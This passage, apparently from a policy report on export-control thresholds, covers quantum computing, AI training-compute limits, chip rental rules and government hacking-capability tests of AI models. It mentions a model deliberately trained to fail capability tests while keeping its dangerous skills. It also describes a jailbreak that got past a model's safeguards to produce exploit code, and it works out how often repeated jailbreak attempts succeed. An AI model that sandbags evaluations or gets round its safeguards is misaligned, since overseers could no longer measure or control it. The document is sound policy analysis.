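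However, the findings would be difficult to use as a public criterion for export control. The plans contain trade secrets, so DARPA has good reason to keep much of the evidence confidential, and exporters could not check their products against it. DARPA also judges whether a company is likely to succeed years from now, which does not determine whether its current 100-qubit machine needs a licence. Chinese companies do not submit their plans to DARPA, so the review gives little direct evidence of foreign availability. Finally, a computer could pay for itself by designing catalysts and still be unable to break encryption in a useful time, and a government might pay more for a code-breaking computer than its results would sell for.

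### Expert forecasts

One way to estimate the timing is to ask experts directly. In 2024 Michele Mosca and Marco Piani published a survey of 32 specialists for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation. They asked how likely it was that, by various dates, a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. On average, the specialists put the likelihood of this happening in the next ten years at between 19% and 34%.

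That spread arises partly because the experts chose from broad ranges of probability, and the average depends on whether one reads each range at its low or high end. The spread therefore does not show how far the experts disagreed with one another. An official could use the survey to argue for urgency, since even a 19% chance of losing much of the world's encryption is serious, while another could point out that most of the probability lay more than ten years away.

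The survey also came before Gidney's 2025 estimate, at a time when the leading figure for ordinary superconducting hardware was still 20 million qubits. Its definition would exclude a machine that took five days to break a key, although such a machine would be dangerous, but would include the 3.18-million-qubit design of Sharma and Lau because it needs only 16 hours. Forecasts like this are useful for planning, but an official cannot use them to judge how close a particular machine is to the threshold.

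### Deadlines for new encryption

Governments can protect their own data without settling how far away a code-breaking quantum computer is. One reason to act early, given in the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Executive Order 14412, 2026), is that adversaries may be collecting encrypted American information now to read once they have a large quantum computer.

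Executive Order 14412 sets dates instead of a technical threshold. According to *Trump Signs PQC Executive Order 14412 with Hard 2030 and 2031 Deadlines* (2026), the most important federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by 31 December 2030 and to sign data by 31 December 2031. Key agreement comes first because an adversary can record a message today and decrypt it later, whereas forging a signature requires a working quantum computer at the time. A proposed rule, due on 19 December 2026, would also give federal contractors until the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration.

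NIST has aligned its timetable with the order. Its final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), supports the order and lists the methods that organisations must replace. After 2035, NIST's standards will no longer allow methods vulnerable to quantum computers (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

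A simple rule popularized by Mosca shows why a rough forecast is enough. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a code-breaking computer exists. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the data will be exposed. A hospital that must keep medical records private for 20 years and needs five years to replace its systems is already late if the computer arrives in less than 25 years. The hospital doesn't need to know whether *z* is 8 or 18, or which kind of qubit the computer will use.

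A hospital that changes its encryption ten years early spends some money sooner than necessary, but its patients lose nothing. Gidney supports retiring vulnerable systems after 2030 for a similar reason, not because he expects large quantum computers to exist by then: "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Export officials have no such margin for error. If they assume that every quantum computer is dangerous, they stop sales of harmless ones, and if they wait for certainty, the machines may already be abroad.

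The deadlines must reflect some judgement about *z*, and officials may bring them forward if the estimates keep falling. They also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. But the order would work the same way if the best attack needed half a million qubits instead of a million, whereas an export threshold based on the capability to break encryption would need a new number.

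## AI models controlled by the amount of training computation

American officials set a threshold for controlling AI models based on the amount of computation used in training. In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule limited sales of AI chips to most of the world and added entry 4E091 to the control list. This entry covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained using at least 10²⁶ operations.

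### What counted towards the threshold

The count included all of a model's training, even later stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with extra data. It left out the work of collecting and selecting the training data.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, this takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the weights need no licence. The company then uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the company can no longer freely copy the weights to a data centre abroad.

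An exception let companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, keep such weights in secure facilities in most countries. By default, officials would refuse licences to export the weights to other companies outside the partner group. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Customers could still use the models over the internet. Foreign employees of American and partner companies could work with the weights without a deemed export licence.

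### Why officials chose training compute

The bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights and the amounts of data and compute. It also cited a general consensus that more compute gives better results "given a fixed model architecture". That condition matters because developers frequently change their designs.

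Compute also has practical advantages. Developers set a compute budget before training, so a company can tell in advance whether it will need a licence. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is also hard to hide, because even 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about nine and a half months to complete it.

The bureau's reasons for choosing 10²⁶ operations resemble those behind the lower and upper bounds for supercomputers. It argued that controlling models trained with fewer operations would be ineffective because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. It also reported that government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make threatening activities much easier. But this forecast covered a whole class of models and lacked the separate estimates for each use that supported the supercomputer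 bounds. The bureau acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

### Published models

The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The bureau knew of no such model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks for the time being. For example, small companies could build products on these models, and independent researchers could study their dangers.

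Developers could also train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control. The bureau's explanation put the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations or more, while the law firm Perkins Coie gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Under this treatment, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to put them on a public website. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of the regulation, includes security guidelines for data centres that expressly allow companies to publish weights intentionally. The bureau was relying on developers' commercial interest in keeping their best models private.

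The threshold would also have risen automatically as better models were published, like the one in the Top500 proposal for supercomputers. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to train a model that matched the best published one on a combination of widely used benchmarks, or standard tests. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

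However, some developers need more operations than others to train a model of the same ability. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations because its methods were inefficient. If officials use that figure, the threshold triples, and a more skilled company can export, without a licence, a far more capable closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶. If officials instead use the smallest number that any company would need, say 5 × 10²⁵, the threshold stays at 10²⁶, and a company needs a licence for a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ even if it is weaker than the published one. The bureau expected exporters to classify their own models, with technical advice from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

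### From non-enforcement to rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the department told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies over the rule's impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Friendly countries outside the group of 18, such as Poland and Switzerland, faced limits on how many advanced chips they could buy, which helps explain the allies' protests. The department spoke of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", according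 to the law firm Pillsbury. Neither law firm mentions a weakness in the threshold for model weights as a reason.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule, which an agency must submit to Congress before it can take effect. On 12 May 2026 GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, because it suspended the requirements for every company. The decision was about procedure and did not assess whether the controls were sensible. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, although nobody was enforcing it. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

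The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed entry 4E091. The bureau noted that it had never enforced the rule, so there is no record of licensing decisions to judge the threshold by. But developers trained many models in the 22 months before the rescission, so it is possible to see how well the 10²⁶ threshold would have lasted.

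### The same ability with fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, for example by choosing better data or improving the model's design. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to train models for several tasks was falling faster than Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

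Measuring this efficiency requires a stable scale of ability, but most benchmarks stop being useful once models can answer nearly every question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

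*α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a year's progress would raise that score to 89%.

Researchers can compare how much compute earlier and later models needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, the January 2025 threshold, a developer could match its ability two years later with 10²⁶ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, operations. This is less than 3% of the threshold, so the rule would not require a licence for the later model.

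Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in the same month as the AI Diffusion Rule, gave a threefold gain a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses an older rate of one doubling every 16 months as one example. The table shows how many operations would match the original 10²⁶ at each rate.

| Gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
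|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Even at the slowest rate, officials would have had to lower the threshold by about two-thirds in two years to keep covering the same ability. The fastest rate is less certain than its apparent precision suggests, because it depends on which models researchers compare. If one developer wastes compute, the next efficient model looks like a bigger advance. Ho and colleagues also assume that one number can describe a model's ability, but they found exceptions, such as Claude models that did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A government worried about hacking would want to know how fast efficiency is improving at hacking, which may differ from the average.

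In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post suggests that the company's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

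If the AI Diffusion Rule had been in force, it would therefore have missed several of the advanced models it was meant to cover. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high, which weakens the argument that training compute is hard to hide. Outsiders may be able to see a company's huge data centre, but they cannot easily tell how much of its computation went into one model rather than into experiments or serving customers. A company can calculate the training compute for its own model, but an official needs the company's records to check the figure.

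### Reinforcement learning, running time and copying

Part of the gain comes from what developers do after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after that stage. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Reinforcement learning can account for such a gap because it improves problem-solving without changing pretraining loss.

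Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a similar index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The AI Diffusion Rule counted the operations used for reinforcement learning but gave them the same weight as pretraining operations, even if they improved a model's abilities much more.

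The rule did not count the computation used to run the finished model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared how many tokens AI agents needed to solve 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Tasks that take people longer generally required more tokens, so an agent can fail at a task only because its token budget is too small. A buyer with plenty of chips can therefore complete more tasks with the same model weights.

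Running a model on a single task takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. If it processes 10 million tokens on a difficult hacking task, it uses 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-millionth of the threshold. Adding these operations to the training count would hardly change the total, even if the attack would have failed without them.

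A developer can also copy much of a stronger model's ability by training a smaller one on its answers, a method called distillation. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps its weights in its home country. It uses the model to write worked solutions to millions of problems, then adds them to the training data for a model with 100 billion weights. Training the smaller model on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% of the threshold. The smaller model is usually weaker than the original, but it can be much better than a model trained only on ordinary text. The computation used to write the solutions would probably not have counted either, since the rule left out the collection of training data. A foreign competitor could do something similar by paying for answers over the internet, which the rule allowed.

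### Compute as a first filter

Despite these weaknesses, training compute can help officials decide which models to examine more closely. Most AI models, such as spam filters and number-plate readers, need a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a frontier model. With a compute threshold, officials would clear these models without testing them. They would also have notice of a large new model before its training ended.

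Officials can set a compute threshold much lower for testing than for export controls, because mistakes do less harm. If a harmless model exceeds a testing threshold, its developer loses some time and money, but if it exceeds an export threshold with a presumption of denial, the developer can lose the sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a given level of ability needs less hardware each year, so the amount of compute that governments monitor must expand over time or be large from the start. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ would cover the same ability for about 15 months longer if efficiency rose sixfold a year, or about 25 months longer if it rose threefold. But no practical threshold would catch every distilled model or show what a buyer could achieve by running a small model for longer.

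Two trends also push an export threshold in opposite directions. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a dangerous ability, so officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering it. Stronger published models make it pointless to control weaker closed ones, so officials would have to raise it. The AI Diffusion Rule provided only for automatic increases. If a published model has the dangerous ability, no threshold can meet both requirements, and requiring a licence for closed models of similar ability achieves little.

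In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss is a result of training, so it reflects efficiency improvements that a count of operations does not capture.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's summary, he also objected that companies could change the loss by altering the training or the test format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on the capability index against o3's 149. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so the values are not directly comparable. An export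 rule based on loss would need to test every model on the same texts with the same procedure, and even then it could rank GPT-4.5 above the more capable o3.

### Renting chips abroad

The bureau's November 2026 rule replaced the control on weights with a further control on hardware. American rules already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that export rules did not cover providing cloud computing.

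Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Officials decide case by case. A data centre operator that later takes on such a customer may also need a licence. The bureau exempted systems that recommend products or posts because it did not consider them the same kind of threat.

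"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, about as much as Nvidia's H100. A Chinese company could rent up to 750 such chips at one data centre without triggering the control.

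Like the old supercomputer score, the chip measure is a theoretical peak that anyone can calculate from the specifications. Chips also have advantages over weights as a target for controls, because a data centre can count its chips and nobody can copy them electronically. Limiting access to chips restricts both training and using models, so it also covers the computation needed to run a model, which the weights threshold did not include.

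But the limit is on speed rather than on the total amount of computation. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 of these chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. If methods improve sixfold a year, after two years the same ability would need only 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which the chips could complete in about 107 days. To keep a particular ability from a rival, officials would have to keep lowering this threshold too. If the aim is to keep the rival behind, the limit can last longer, because a competitor with a hundred times as many chips also benefits from better methods.

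The company could also spread its work over several providers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up computing power across data centres when their operators link them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should cover most attempts to divide one large training run, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is easier to divide because each copy can work on its own. Ten unconnected data centres could each rent the company 700 chips to run copies of the model without exceeding the threshold.

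## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release

In 2026 the US government also began testing AI models for the ability it feared most, breaking into computer systems. These tests check for that ability directly, and a company can let officials run them before releasing the model to customers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model could find very complicated flaws and develop ways to exploit them, and Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws.

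Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name of more than 500 letters. A tester who notices the crash has found a flaw. To exploit it, an attacker still has to work out which long name will make the program reveal its passwords, which can take an expert weeks or be impossible.

Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A count of thousands of flaws is weak evidence of progress unless someone also runs an older model on the same software with the same effort.

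### How a capability test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave the AI model Claude Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

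Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real intruder has to link dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a mock company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

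A test with many steps can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. If a test has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only 3% of its attempts. At 96% per step it will complete 27%, and at 99% it will complete 72%. This calculation is rough, because real models can recover from some mistakes. But it suggests that officials who wait for the first complete success will get little warning, and that they should also track the average number of steps completed.

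Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The exact rate hardly matters for some attackers, because someone who succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But in a guarded network, the first failure might alert the security team. The Last Ones had no security team and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

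The testers' choices can change the result as much as the model does.

| Choice | Makes success more likely | Makes success less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A budget of 100 million tokens | A budget of 2.5 million tokens |
| Tools | Software built to help the model plan and use hacking tools | A simple program that passes on its commands |
| Safeguards | Off | On |
| Defenders | None | A security team that responds to alerts |
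| Starting position | Inside the network | Outside it |

AISI gave each attempt on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. For another set of tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, to compare models over several years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses those tests to estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

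In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, a rate that amounts to almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the small budget, so AISI could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. The small budget keeps the figures comparable, but an official who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs results from tests with a large budget.

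A model can also change after officials have tested it, so an approval based on those tests can be out of date within weeks. In April Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second mock network. By May Anthropic had supplied a newer version under the same name, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that made tests like these part of federal policy. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold score. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

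The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. For example, if a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could start testing as early as 2 August. Politico reported that the period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE.

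A benchmark would cover an efficiently trained model that hacks well, which a compute threshold could miss. But this benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model if it was mediocre at breaking into networks.

The order does not define the threshold, and experts at IAPS, an AI policy institute, said it left open the consequential question of how to decide which models qualify. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models under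 a different law.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

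The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly uses letters like this directive to stop chip exports to particular buyers, often in China, but calls the directive's breadth unprecedented. Some observers suspected the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

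Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one of which regulates exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he feared such use in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But the restriction also applied to, for example, a Norwegian schoolteacher, and the letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

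The other provision, section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In eight years it had led to one control on AI, the narrow entry for software that analyzes satellite images. Then the department used it to restrict two of the most capable models in the world, without adding a list entry or setting a threshold. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

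It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The deemed export rule covers releases of technology or source code, but a Fable user only types requests and reads answers, without seeing the weights or the code. The department could argue that online access lets a rival copy much of the model's ability through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner that version is not a deemed export. The control list's unenforced entry for model weights did not restrict online use either.

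### The evidence behind the suspension

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the letter, that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

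Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the abilities in the report would fail the foreign availability test, because a Chinese intelligence officer could already get them from a Chinese model.

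Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and its tests covered only the flaws in the report. A cautious official might reply that the flaws mattered less than the gap in the safeguards. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a better jailbreak might give anyone abilities that Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. Anthropic answers that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses, and that this jailbreak allowed only routine defensive work. The company had set its safeguards to block many harmless requests to leave a safety margin.

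Officials have published no results to support their position. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, does such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick for the evidence in a letter on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which standards and technical evaluations the department had used, whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had tested every model against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Publishing a threshold would have answered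 most of these questions in advance.

On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The settlement changed the safeguards but not the underlying model's abilities, so a benchmark of hacking ability run with the safeguards off would not have shown the change.

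Safeguards lack a yardstick too. Anthropic notes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

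The first criterion resembles foreign availability. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. But the criteria, like the bureau's review questions for emerging technologies, have no published weights or passing mark, so a government could accept all four scores and still disagree with a company about whether to withdraw a model.

The episode may also have affected the voluntary framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes an anonymous legal expert who asked why a developer would cooperate if it believed the government's tests were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. Kessler, by contrast, told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order. Developers may well take part for that reason, but their participation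 would then be less voluntary than the order implies.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

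By mid-October the framework was still not public. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system for AI models. His questions include which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. AISI published tests of two OpenAI models in December, so at least one American company did share its models with a foreign government.

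There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, because developers who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving it able to do similar dangerous ones. The tasks might also reveal flaws that the NSA knows about and has not yet repaired. These reasons do not explain why the White House has withheld the unclassified framework, which presumably covers matters such as deadlines and the protection of trade secrets.

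Secrecy also does less harm here than in an ordinary control list entry. Exporters have to classify their own products, but under the order the NSA classifies the model and a developer only has to ask. However, the developer may have to spend a great deal on training before it has a model worth testing, and it cannot predict the classification as it could with a limit on compute.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If a faulty test makes a dangerous model look harmless, nobody outside the agencies can notice. The federation proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations. These centres already do secret work for the government, so they could examine the tests without publishing them, and they don't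 depend on AI developers for money. The checks would take extra time and staff, but they would address the main objection and keep most of the benefits of secrecy. DARPA already uses independent specialists in a similar way to examine quantum companies' confidential plans.

### Zero Energy

After the success on The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way to break in, so nobody could be sure beforehand that it could be broken into. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable flaw.

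AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

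Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than 3 in 10. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher than that. But the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

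The error makes it harder to say how the models would do against a real company. It matters less for comparing the models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed. Readers can allow for the error because AISI disclosed it, which they could not do for a mistake in a classified benchmark.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, which it had never given to an earlier model. OODA Loop says a model reaches this level if it can, on its own, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a whole attack on a difficult target from a general instruction. AISI believes its results support the rating.

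The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it tested the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which requires the model to carry out an attack from planning to completion.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
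| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but how much better depends on the test. If officials set the threshold at taking over Zero Energy, they would cover GPT-6 Astra and exempt GPT-5.6 Sol. Requiring a model to solve an elite challenge would exempt both, while requiring 15% on the hard challenges would cover both. The difficulty labels are also an uncertain guide, because GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. A classified benchmark involves the same choices, but outsiders cannot see how the NSA made them.

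The results with safeguards off also differ from what a customer could achieve. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance could differ because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely, but the calculation shows that a refusal rate above 90% is not enough on its own to keep out a persistent attacker.

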